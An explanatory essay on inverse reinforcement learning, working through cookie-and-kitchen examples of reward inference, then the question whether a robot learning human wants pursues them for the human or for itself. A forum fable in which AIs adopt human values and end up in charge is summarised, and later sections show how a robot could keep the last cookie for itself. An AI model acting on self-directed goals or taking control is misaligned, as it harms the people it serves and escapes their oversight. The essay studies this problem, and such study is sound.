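# Inverse reinforcement learning from human behaviour, and whether it infers what people actually want

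## How inverse reinforcement learning turns choices into a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine learning problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL reverses this by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward. The agent is usually a person, such as a taxi driver choosing roads, a pilot flying a model helicopter, or somebody taking food out of a kitchen.

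Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful because rewards are often hard to write down. Chess has a simple one (1 for a win, minus 1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on robots. A cook who cannot state the reward can still scramble an egg while a machine records the process. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Their reward function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

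A more ambitious hope than better routes is that the inferred reward is what the person wants, so that a machine could pursue it for them in situations nobody has demonstrated. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the steps from a choice to a reward, most of which rest on assumptions about the person.

### A kitchen as a decision process

Most of this work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each way an action can change the state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

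Suppose a person comes into a kitchen where there is a jar of cookies and a bowl of apples. The possible states are that the person is in the doorway, is at the counter, is eating a cookie, is eating an apple, or has left. In the doorway, they can walk to the counter or leave. At the counter, they can try to take a cookie or take an apple. If the lid of the jar sticks one time in ten, trying to take a cookie leads to eating one with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 they stay at the counter. The states, actions and probabilities make up the world model.

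The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, for how good it is for the agent. Suppose it gives 2 to taking a cookie and 0 to everything else, and suppose from here on that the lid never sticks. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, possibly with probabilities, such as "walk to the counter, then take a cookie". Value is the total reward that the person can expect from a state onward. Walking from the doorway to the counter has a reward of 0, but the doorway still has value because it leads to the counter, where the person can take a cookie. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, gamma. With gamma at 0.9, the counter has a value of 2 and the doorway a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

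In general the value of an action a in a state s, for which the usual letter is Q, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + gamma × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, which equals the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s. This is the Bellman equation, and ordinary reinforcement learning consists largely of solving it.

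In the inverse problem, the reward R is unknown. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem, partly with models of human and animal behaviour in mind, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms. They define the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The observer has either the person's entire policy or, more realistically, a finite set of trajectories, each a list of states and the actions taken in them. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task a little more loosely as finding the reward that best explains a set of perfectly observed trajectories, given an MDP without its reward.

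IRL needs three things before it can infer a reward. The first is a world model, which describes what each action leads to. The observer must know this, and IRL usually assumes that the person knows it too, and correctly. The second is the set of actions open to the person. This is strictly part of the world model, but it is listed separately because IRL learns by comparing what someone did with what they could have done instead. Someone who takes an apple reveals much more about their tastes if the cookie jar next to it is full than if it is empty. The third is a rule linking reward to choice, which gives the likelihood of each action under any supposed reward.

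### The choice rule and one inference in full

The simplest such rule is that people always take the best action. It breaks the first time a habitual cookie-eater takes an apple, because an event with probability zero has happened. So most later work uses noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a′))

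The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Statisticians call this formula a softmax or multinomial logit. Beta, the rationality coefficient, sets how closely choice follows value. At beta 0 the person is equally likely to pick any action. As beta grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. In between, mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than those that lose little, which is the rule's main attraction. Its main weakness is that it treats every departure from the best action as random, although people also err systematically.

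Suppose an observer has two hypotheses about the person at the counter. Under hypothesis C, a cookie is worth 2 and an apple 0, and under hypothesis A the values are reversed. The observer initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and sets beta to 1. Nothing follows the snack, so the value of each action is its reward.

The person takes a cookie. If C is true, the probability of that was exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. If A is true it was 1 / 8.39, or 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

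P(C | cookie) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

If the person takes a cookie again the next day, the same update raises the probability of C from 0.88 to (0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12), or 0.98. Each cookie multiplies the odds on C by exp(2), about 7.4, and each apple divides them by the same factor, so a cookie followed by an apple returns the odds to their starting value.

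How fast the observer becomes confident depends heavily on beta, with the rewards held at 2 and 0:

| beta | Probability of C after one cookie | After two cookies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

The more carefully an observer assumes people choose, the more it infers from one cookie. If it assumes they choose at random, it learns nothing even from a thousand. The 0.98 also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. Suppose it considers a third, that the person is indifferent and both snacks are worth 0, and gives all three equal priors. After two cookies, the probability of C is then 0.75 and that of indifference is 0.24, because an indifferent person takes two cookies in a row a quarter of the time.

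Doubling beta to 2 and halving the rewards, so that C now makes the cookie worth 1, leaves every probability in the calculation unchanged, because the exponent is 2 × 1 instead of 1 × 2. Choices therefore determine only the product of beta and the reward. A person who loves cookies and chooses carelessly can leave the same record as a person who mildly prefers them and chooses with care. The usual remedy is to fix the noise scale by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), for instance, sets it to 1 and absorbs it into the reward. That is harmless for predicting choices in the same kitchen, but it means an inferred reward of 2 measures liking relative to noise. Comparing how much two people care about cookies requires some other reason to believe they are equally careful.

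### Maximum margin

With only two candidate rewards, we can try both, but a real problem has infinitely many, and many of those fit the same behaviour. The main families of IRL methods differ in how they choose among them.

Ng and Russell kept the strict rule that the person acts optimally, and ran straight into the fact that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Their approach begins by describing every reward that would make the observed policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Then the person collects the current state's reward whichever action they take, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. As Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation, what remains is the requirement that the chosen action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action would lead to. Under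 a fixed policy, values are just discounted sums of rewards, so the requirement is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards:

(P₁ − Pₐ) (I − gamma P₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of every state, P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the person's chosen actions, Pₐ is the corresponding table for an alternative action a, and I is the identity matrix. Each alternative has one such set.

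A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these conditions, so Ng and Russell picked, among the rewards that satisfy them, the one that maximises the gap in value between the chosen action and the next best, summed over states. A cap on the size of any reward stops the gap from growing forever, and a penalty on the total size of the rewards favours solutions with few non-zero entries. All of this is linear, so a standard linear program solves it. Too heavy a penalty brings back the all-zero reward; *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) shows how to choose a weight that gives a sparse reward without that collapse.

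When the observer has only trajectories, the method becomes a loop, set out as an algorithm in *Inverse Optimization* (2021). It starts with a guessed reward, solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for that reward, and adds the resulting policy to a list of rivals. It then finds a new reward under which the demonstrations do as well as possible against every rival on the list, and repeats these steps until the reward settles. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a loop of this kind with rewards that were weighted sums of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state or action, such as how sweet a snack is or how many steps it takes to fetch. Using features means estimating one weight per feature instead of one number per state. They proved that the loop stops after a small number of iterations with a policy that performs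 nearly as well as the expert's by the expert's own reward, "even though we may never recover" that reward. The result is therefore more useful for building a robot that drives well than for learning what the driver cares about.

The margin is a tie-breaker, not evidence of how strongly anyone feels. Applied to the counter alone, without the penalty, it gives the cookie the highest reward the cap allows and the apple the lowest, whether the person adores cookies or barely prefers them. It also works poorly when choices are inconsistent. If the person takes four cookies and then an apple, all five choices are optimal only if the two snacks have exactly equal rewards, which leaves no margin to maximise.

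### Bayesian IRL

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) apply the method of the cookie calculation to a whole space of reward functions instead of just C and A. They start with a prior probability distribution over these functions. For any candidate, they solve the MDP to get the value of each action, apply the softmax rule to get the probability of each observed choice, and multiply these probabilities together to get the likelihood. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

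That constant is a sum over all possible rewards, which nobody can compute, so the method draws samples instead. It changes the current candidate slightly and divides the new candidate's posterior by the old one's, which cancels the constant. If the new candidate is better, it replaces the old one. If it is worse, it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the ratio. After many steps, the candidates visited are a fair sample from the posterior, and their spread shows the observer where there is little evidence. For example, if the person has never had a bowl of grapes in front of them, the sampled rewards for grapes vary as much as they did under the prior.

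The approach takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward requires solving another MDP. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments. Ng and Russell's margin method also relies on a prior, though an unstated one. Rawat and Rust report that the method picks the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

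### Maximum entropy

The most widely used family of methods comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). These methods add up each feature along the paths that people took, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and require the model to match these feature counts on average. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the average feature counts, so any behaviour that matches them earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. The argument requires a complete list of features. If the person also minds crumbs on the floor and no feature counts crumbs, two behaviours can match on every listed feature and still differ in how much the person likes them.

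Plenty of different behaviours have the same totals. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle of maximum entropy is to take the most spread-out distribution that fits the facts, on the ground that any other would build in preferences the facts do not support. For whole paths through a world without chance, the result is a softmax again:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

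Here f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path, θ is the list of weights, with beta folded into it, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. Fitting θ means making the observed paths as probable as possible, and the gradient, the direction in which to move each weight, turns out to be very simple:

gradient = feature totals in the demonstrations − feature totals the model expects

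In the kitchen example, the single feature is 1 for a cookie and 0 for an apple, and the person takes a cookie on 88 days out of 100. With a starting weight of 0, the model predicts a cookie half the time. The gradient is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, so the weight rises to 0.38. The model now predicts a cookie 59 per cent of the time, so the gradient is 0.29 and the weight rises to 0.67. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches the observed rate, and the weight settles very near 2, where the model also predicts 88 per cent. Hypothesis C gave the cookie the same reward, but this method finds it without anyone proposing it first.

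In a road network, the expected feature totals take more computation. A backward pass from the destination computes how much exponentiated reward lies ahead of each junction, and the ratios between roads give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the starting point then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each road. Multiplying these visits by each road's features and summing gives the expected totals. The algorithm compares them with the totals from the demonstrations, adjusts the weights, and repeats the process.

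Ziebart and colleagues did this with GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route, 75.3 for a margin method, and 77.3 for a softmax over individual turns, the kind used in Bayesian IRL. The model therefore predicted routes slightly better than the alternatives, but nobody asked the drivers whether the learned costs of left turns and local roads matched what they cared about.

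The maximum-entropy model and the model of individual turns are both softmaxes, and they differ at forks. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A softmax over paths gives each a third. A softmax over turns that scores each turn by the best path beyond it sees two equally good turns at the first fork, gives each a half, and then splits one of those halves again, so that the paths get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The cure, if one wants to keep working turn by turn, is to score a state by a softened maximum:

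V(s) = (1 / beta) × log Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a))

When beta is 1, the two equal paths ahead now add log 2 to the value of the shared stretch, so each of the three paths again has a probability of one third. This way of calculating value is the soft Bellman equation, and it describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy.

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the person's choices, so a model that maximises it tends to favour actions with unpredictable and possibly risky outcomes. Gleave and Toyer explain that Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by counting only the randomness in the choice at each step, given what the person knows at that point.

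### What economists make of the same equations

Economists arrived at this mathematics separately and earlier. Since the 1980s they have used dynamic discrete choice models to estimate preferences from sequences of decisions. In these models, the person's reward for an action is R(s, a) plus an extra term that only the person sees, which might reflect how ripe the apples look that day or whether there was cake at lunch. The person takes this term into account and always picks the best action, but the choices look random to the researcher. If the terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale 1/beta, then the probability of each choice is exactly the softmax, and the values obey the soft Bellman equation.

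The two fields can fit the same data and get the same numbers while disagreeing about why a person made the unusual choice of an apple. In the economists' reading, the apple was the right choice that day, for reasons the observer couldn't see. In Bayesian IRL, it was a mistake. The entropy version, taken literally, implies that the person likes to randomise, and Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone would. They also mention a more sympathetic interpretation from economics, in which entropy represents the cost of gathering information before choosing.

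The disagreement hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a good deal for a machine designed to help people. Under hypothesis C at beta 1, suppose a robot can either let the person choose or hand over a cookie every time. If the apples are mistakes, letting the person choose yields 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average and handing over the cookie yields 2, so the robot should hand over the cookie. If the apples reflect reasons the robot cannot see, letting the person choose is worth log(exp(2) + exp(0)) = 2.13, because the person takes the apple exactly when it is the better snack, so the robot should let them choose. No amount of data on cookie and apple choices at this counter can show which explanation is right.

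The economists' account also relies on strained assumptions. Rawat and Rust say that the Gumbel distribution and the independence of the unseen terms from one day to the next are both restrictive, and were chosen to keep the computation manageable. Someone who has gone off cookies for a month has an unseen reason that persists from day to day, which the standard model can't represent.

### Copying, inferring and comparing

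Inverse reinforcement learning isn't strictly necessary if the aim is only to reproduce what a person does. The simplest form of imitation learning fits a policy directly from the actions people took in each state, without assuming that they were optimising anything. The argument for inferring a reward instead is that, as Arora and Doshi point out, even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. If the cookie jar is moved to the other end of the counter, a robot that copied a person's reach will miss it, but a robot that has learned that a cookie has a reward of 2 can plan a new reach.

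Only the right reward has that advantage, and a reward can fit the behaviour well without being right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that a perfect fit can be easy to get. One can copy the policy and set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. This reward explains the behaviour completely, but because people nearly always walk in from the doorway, it makes them seem to enjoy doing so for its own sake.

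A reward can also be inferred from comparisons, as is common in training language models. A person sees two answers, or two short clips of a robot, and says which is better. The standard model of that judgement is the softmax with two options, in which the probability of preferring answer X to answer Y is exp(beta × R(X)) / (exp(beta × R(X)) + exp(beta × R(Y))). Engineers fit R to many such judgements and then train the language model or robot to score well on it. The cookie calculation applies unchanged, with "says the cookie is better" in place of "takes a cookie".

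Demonstrations cover only the situations that people get themselves into, so they may not distinguish between rewards that differ only in other situations. With comparisons, the questioner picks the situations and can include ones that no competent person would ever bring about. Gleave and Toyer consider this a way around the ambiguity of demonstrations, though it requires more mental work from the person answering. A demonstration also reflects the effort of acting, such as walking to the counter, because the person carries out a choice instead of only judging what is put in front of them.

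## The cookie: does the robot want it for the human or for itself?

The kitchen in the last section had a state in which the person is eating a cookie, and taking the cookie had a reward of 2. "The person" could mean that individual or whoever is at the counter, but the difference doesn't matter while only one person uses the kitchen. It matters once a robot acts on the learned reward there. If the reward is for that individual having a cookie, the robot should fetch them one. If it is for whoever is at the counter having one, the robot should take a cookie for itself, and if only one is left, it should get there before the person does.

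Philgoetz, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this mistake a serious obstacle to giving machines human values, though it may sound like one no engineer would make. Philgoetz had entered a contest with a fable in which AIs adopt human values and end up in charge, and later posted an explanation of why that scenario was harder to escape than it looked. The explanation depends on three ways to interpret a statement about what somebody wants.

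### Three readings of a want

Suppose Ana is at a raffle where the prize is a cookie, and we hear that she wants the winner to get it. She may want whoever holds the winning ticket to get the cookie, because that is how raffles ought to work. Philosophers call this the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), because the description "the winner" is part of what she wants. Or she may want Ben, who happens to hold the winning ticket, to get the cookie, and would want this even if he had lost. This is the de re reading ("about the thing"), in which "the winner" is only our way of referring to Ben.

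A de se desire is about oneself as oneself. Ana's desire to get the cookie herself is de se, and it differs from wanting a person called Ana to get it. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines seeing a man with an ink stain on his collar and not realising that he is looking in a mirror. He thinks "his collar is stained". He might even think "Jason Turner's collar is stained", if selective amnesia has made him forget that he is Jason Turner but not what Jason Turner looks like. He still lacks the belief that his own collar is stained, and it would take that belief to make him change his shirt.

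An AI could easily infer from watching people that "humans care about humans". philgoetz asks what an AI would care about if it adopted this value under each of the three readings of that sentence.

| Reading | What people care about | What the AI would care about |
|---|---|---|
| De re | Humans, that particular species | Humans |
| De dicto | Anything with a certain quality, which humans have | Anything with that quality, possibly AIs more than humans |
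| De se | "Us" | AIs |

Only the de re reading is safe, and philgoetz finds it the least believable. It would mean that, for nearly everything people care about, they had picked their own species by chance from all those on Earth. The de dicto reading needs a smaller coincidence, since the qualities that people cite might occur together and so repeatedly pick out humans. In the fable, people claim to value humans for such qualities, but the AIs turn out to have more of them. The de se reading needs no coincidence, and philgoetz thinks evolutionary theory requires it.

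philgoetz doubts that the obvious fix, replacing every "us" in the copied values with "humans", would work, because an AI has to remember why it holds a value in order to weigh it against others. If a hundred values are all held because they are good for us, they all depend on that one reason. After the replacement, they would look like a hundred separate values with no reasons behind them, and an AI that held them would be inflexible, like a religious zealot. philgoetz allows that some numerical adjustment might compensate for this, and that IRL may even be the only method with a chance of success, because it can keep adjusting the copy until it behaves like the original.

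### What an observer learns from human24

Charlie Steiner, who has a doctorate in physics and writes independently about value learning, replied that IRL does not have this problem. If an AI watches a particular person, human24, try to get a cookie, it learns to want human24 to get a cookie. It would learn to want a cookie for itself only if somebody did special work to make that happen. Steiner argued that IRL infers the human's desires in terms of a given model of the world and of what the human can do in it. The AI can then pursue those desires using a model of what it can do itself. It never takes human24's place. Steiner allowed that the problem might arise for vaguer proposals to learn human values "and then want that".

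PhilGoetz, as the writer's name is spelled on the forum LessWrong, raised several objections in *All of PhilGoetz's Comments + Replies*. He argued that, for values in general, we often want the AI to act as the human would, whereas Steiner's robot would only want the human to act that way. He also argued that "human wants cookie" is far too little information to act on. People weigh how healthy the cookie is, how tasty it is, and how hungry they are, and a robot that ignored all this would behave "like a paper-clipper, but with cookies" (a paper-clipper is an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips). Finally, he questioned whether a coherent agent could understand human values well enough to promote them while keeping them separate from its own, since it would have to support values it disagreed with.

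The complaint about missing reasons is fair, but it would apply just as much to a robot that knew whose cookie it was. The doubt about coherence seems weaker. A nurse who hates coffee can bring a patient a cup without inner conflict, and another commenter on the post asked whether people don't care more about their children than about themselves. The first rejoinder is harder to dismiss, because there are values that we would want a robot to hold as its own.

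Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) also use coffee to illustrate the same difficulty in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, shows that they want coffee, and a robot can learn this by IRL, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They call this flaw obvious and easy to fix. They say the robot should always aim to maximise the human's reward, and learning about that reward should only make it better at doing so. Their model is a game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that does not, and both players receive the human's reward. If the human likes coffee, the robot gets reward when the human drinks some and gains nothing by drinking it itself.

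That settles whose reward the robot pursues, provided the reward specifies whose coffee it is. Whether IRL specifies this by default, as Steiner says, depends on the features.

### Two features that always agree

In the last section's example, human24 chooses a cookie on 88 days out of 100. We can replace the single feature in that example with two. The person-naming feature is 1 when human24 has the cookie, and the actor-relative feature is 1 when whoever is acting has the cookie.

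| What happens | human24 has the cookie | Whoever is acting has the cookie |
|---|---|---|
| human24 takes the cookie | 1 | 1 |
| human24 takes an apple | 0 | 0 |
| The robot gives human24 the cookie | 1 | 0 |
| The robot keeps the cookie | 0 | 1 |

The demonstrations contain only the top two rows, where the columns are identical. If each feature has a weight, the reward when human24 takes a cookie is the sum of the weights, so we can infer only that sum from the choices. Weights of 2 on the person-naming feature and 0 on the other predict that human24 takes a cookie 88 per cent of the time, but so does any other pair that adds up to 2, such as 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and minus 3.

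These rewards can lead the robot to act differently. Suppose one cookie remains, and the robot can hand it to human24 or keep it. With weights of 2 and 0, handing it over gives a reward of 2 and keeping it gives 0. With weights of 0 and 2, keeping it gives 2 and handing it over gives 0. With weights of 1 and 1, both actions give 1, so the robot is indifferent.

The maximum-entropy method ends with both weights at 1 if they start at zero. The gradient is the same for both features, 0.38 at the first step, so the weights rise by equal amounts until their sum reaches 2. If the person-naming weight starts at 0.5 and the other at 0, they finish at 1.25 and 0.75, because equal steps preserve the difference between them, and the robot hands over the cookie. If the starting values are swapped, the robot keeps the cookie, so its behaviour depends on starting values that nobody chose with this question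 in mind.

Bayesian IRL does no better. Suppose the observer considers only two rewards, one with weights of 2 and 0 and the other with weights of 0 and 2. Both give every observed choice the same probability, so the odds between them stay where they started, however many choices the observer sees. Penalising complicated rewards does not help either. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours splitting them evenly, which leaves the robot indifferent. A penalty on their absolute sizes, which tends to favour few non-zero weights, is the same for 2 and 0 as for 0 and 2.

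Steiner's reply therefore holds if the designer has supplied the feature that names the person and left out the other one. That choice is natural when the world model describes the kitchen from the outside, with human24 and the robot as two things in it. It is much less natural when the model describes the kitchen from the actor's viewpoint, for example through a head-mounted camera, because a hand holding a cookie then looks much the same whoever's hand it is.

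### Observations that would separate them

More days of watching human24 at the counter won't help the observer tell the two rewards apart, because human24 is always the one acting. The observer needs a case from the bottom half of the table. The easiest way to get one is to show human24 two clips, one of the robot handing over the last cookie and one of the robot keeping it, and ask which is better. With beta at 1, the person-naming reward gives a probability of 0.88 that human24 prefers the handover, and the actor-relative reward gives 0.12. One answer therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4, as much as a single cookie did between hypotheses C and A in the last section. An angry shout from human24 when the robot bites into the cookie would be similarly informative.

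Steering the robot by remote control also works. If human24 uses a joystick to make the robot's arm pick up the cookie and bring it over, the robot's body performs the action and human24 gets the cookie. But the designer has to define "whoever is acting" as the robot, not the person holding the joystick.

Watching other people is trickier. Suppose human25 finds the last cookie and can either eat it or send it to human24. If everyone shares one reward, and that reward is for human24 having the cookie, human25 eats it with probability 0.12. If everyone shares the actor-relative reward, the probability is 0.88. So when human25 eats the cookie, an observer who considers only these two hypotheses moves quickly towards the actor-relative one. But the probability is also 0.88 if people have different rewards, with human24 wanting human24 to have cookies and human25 wanting human25 to have them.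 Observing more people won't distinguish this hypothesis from the actor-relative one.

The number of coincidences that the third possibility needs can count against it. Suppose the observer thinks each person's favourite could equally well have been any of a hundred people. The chance that three people in a row favour themselves is then one in a million. If the reward is actor-relative, this result is expected. This is a smaller-scale version of philgoetz's argument about species, and it seems right about people. An observer of many people ought to conclude that they mostly want cookies for themselves, and can then predict what human26 will do with the last cookie before human26 arrives.

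The conclusion is a general fact about people. From it, the robot can infer that human24 wants human24 to have a cookie, human25 wants human25 to have one, and so on, but not that the robot should want cookies for itself. The danger philgoetz describes appears only if the robot counts itself among the people the rule covers. The coffee fix rules this out by making the human's reward, worked out for the human, the robot's only objective.

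### When the robot is supposed to take the driver's seat

Sometimes engineers want the robot to take the demonstrator's place. In apprenticeship learning, Abbeel and Ng have a program watch somebody drive on a motorway and then do the driving. Their examples of features are whether "we have just collided with another car" and whether we are in the middle lane, where "we" means the car the agent is driving. Their decision process has a single agent, which is the human during the demonstrations and the program afterwards.

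Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the program does nearly as well as the driver relies on this switch. As in the maximum-entropy method, the program must match the driver's average total for each feature, but here later moments are discounted by gamma. If gamma is 0.9, a car that never leaves the middle lane scores 10 on that feature. Suppose the driver averages 8 for the middle lane and 0 for collisions, while the program averages 7.9 and 0.1. The distance between these two pairs is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. They show that the program's expected reward then differs from the driver's by at most this distance, for any weight vector of length 1 or less.

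The comparison makes sense only if the collision feature counts the driver's collisions when the driver is in control and the program's when the program is. If it counted only crashes involving the driver's car, the program could get a perfect safety score while hitting everyone else on the road. The actor-relative encoding needs no special work, because a designer gets it by writing down a decision process with one agent and then changing who the agent is.

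The actor-relative encoding is safe for driving because what is good for a car with a driver is mostly good for a car with passengers. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward people maximise when they drive is perhaps their "personal happiness", which is hard to express as a function of the state of the traffic. If someone managed to express it and kept the actor-relative encoding, the program would drive to maximise its own happiness. More ordinary features raise the same question. If a taxi driver ends every shift by driving home, the record fits both a reward for reaching that address and a reward for reaching the home of whoever is driving, and a robot taxi should probably have neither.

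PhilGoetz's first rejoinder is strongest when one person's behaviour contains both kinds of want. Suppose human24 likes cookies but never takes one from a child's plate, and the demonstrations fit a weight of 2 on having a cookie and minus 5 on taking one from a child. If both features name human24, a robot that takes the child's cookie and gives it to human24 scores 2 with no penalty, because human24 didn't take it. If both are actor-relative, the robot leaves the child's cookie alone but keeps the jar's cookies for itself. We presumably want the cookie feature to name human24 and the prohibition to apply to whoever is acting.

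One could avoid the mixture by supposing that human24 minds the child losing a cookie, whoever takes it. A weight of minus 5 on that outcome would also stop the robot. But it would make the robot guard the plate against other children too, which human24 may never have thought of. We can't tell which of these rewards is right by watching human24 leave the plate alone, and the robot would behave rather differently under each.

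### Wanting as having a property

The standard account of de se attitudes comes from Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Philosophers usually take the object of a belief or desire to be a proposition. For Lewis, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, those where the belief is true or the desire is satisfied. He liked having a single kind of object for all attitudes, partly because it forces us to be precise. "I want a cat" might mean that I want a cat's company or that I want to be the legal owner of one, and stating the full proposition makes clear which. "Human24 wants a cookie" is ambiguous in the same way, since human24 might want to eat a cookie or to own one, and would take it from the jar in either case.

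But Lewis thought that propositions were the wrong kind of object and that properties would do better. Every proposition has a corresponding property. For the proposition that it will snow, this is the property of living in a world where it will snow, which everyone in such a world has. But some inhabitants of a world also have properties that others lack, and these don't correspond to any proposition.

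Lewis borrows a case from the philosopher John Perry to show that some knowledge about oneself is not knowledge of a proposition. Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library. However many facts he learns about the world, he may still not know that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five on the sixth floor. Lewis also imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they have no proposition left to learn, Lewis describes the missing knowledge as ascribing a property to oneself. On his account, believing a proposition is a special case of this, in which one ascribes to oneself the property of living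 in a certain kind of world.

For desires, this means that wanting a cookie for oneself is wanting to have the property of having a cookie. This can lead to different behaviour from wanting a named person to have one. Suppose human24 is in Lingens's position and believes there is a one in ten chance of being human24. One button sends a cookie to human24, wherever human24 is, and another gives a cookie to whoever presses it. If human24 wants "human24" to have a cookie, the first button has an expected value of 2 and the second 0.2. If human24 wants a cookie de se, the values are reversed. With beta at 1, the probability of pressing the button that rewards the presser is 0.14 in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

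So human24's own choices can separate the two desires, but only if human24 is confused in a way that IRL normally excludes. Knowing the world model doesn't rule out this confusion, since Lewis's gods know their world perfectly and still don't know which god they are. To rule it out, the person must also know which state they are in, as the person in a Markov decision process always does.

Lewis's account also explains why "the robot wants what the human wants" is ambiguous. Turner sees it as an advantage of the account that two people with the same de se belief can believe the same thing. If Turner and David Hume each believe themselves to be Hume, both believe the property of being Hume, but only Hume is right. Desires work in the same way. If human24 and the robot each want the property of having the last cookie, they want the same thing and are rivals for it. A helpful robot must instead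 want human24 to have that property. On the simplest version of the account that Turner discusses, a desire is satisfied when the person who has it gets the desired property, so the robot needs to remember the person as well as the property.

That simple version has trouble with desires about outcomes in which the person does not exist. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that Lewis's theory misrepresents the many desires that rank such outcomes. Turner's example is a wish for world peace. As far as that wish goes, a peaceful world without Turner is better than a warring world without him, but he has no properties in either. His solution is to judge each world from outside, so that a world can count as being the way he wants even if he isn't in it. A reward has a similar gap if its designer records only what happens to human24. Such a reward doesn't distinguish between outcomes after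 human24 dies, although human24 may have cared a great deal about whether the grandchildren would get the cookie recipe. A reward that scores the whole state of the world on human24's behalf can also cover those outcomes.

Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, argues that agency requires thought about the present moment but not de se thought, which would make de se thought less important for action than the mirror and library examples suggest. A policy in a decision process fits this view fairly well. It has to be applied to the current state, but it need not mention who is applying it. If Morgan is right, a robot could fetch human24 a cookie without having an "I" in its goals that might take human24's place.

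### Baking the cookie oneself

Lewis says that a person can want, for example, to shovel snow. A neighbour who clears the drive first does not satisfy that desire, and may make it impossible to satisfy. Such desires are partly about the person doing the thing themselves, so a robot can get them wrong even if it carefully tracks who ends up with the cookie.

Suppose human24 bakes cookies at home, alone, on most days when there are none in the house. Going without is worth 0. Human24 might be an eater, for whom eating a cookie is worth 3 and baking it is worth −1, or a baker, for whom eating and baking are worth 1 each. Baking and then eating a cookie is worth 2 in both cases. Both hypotheses therefore predict that human24 bakes 88 per cent of the time, and they fit the demonstrations equally well.

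Now suppose a robot can bake the cookie instead. That is worth 3 to the eater, who is spared the work, but only 1 to the baker, who would have got 2 from doing the baking. The robot should bake for the eater and let the baker bake. But if its only feature is whether human24 has a cookie, it will bake for both.

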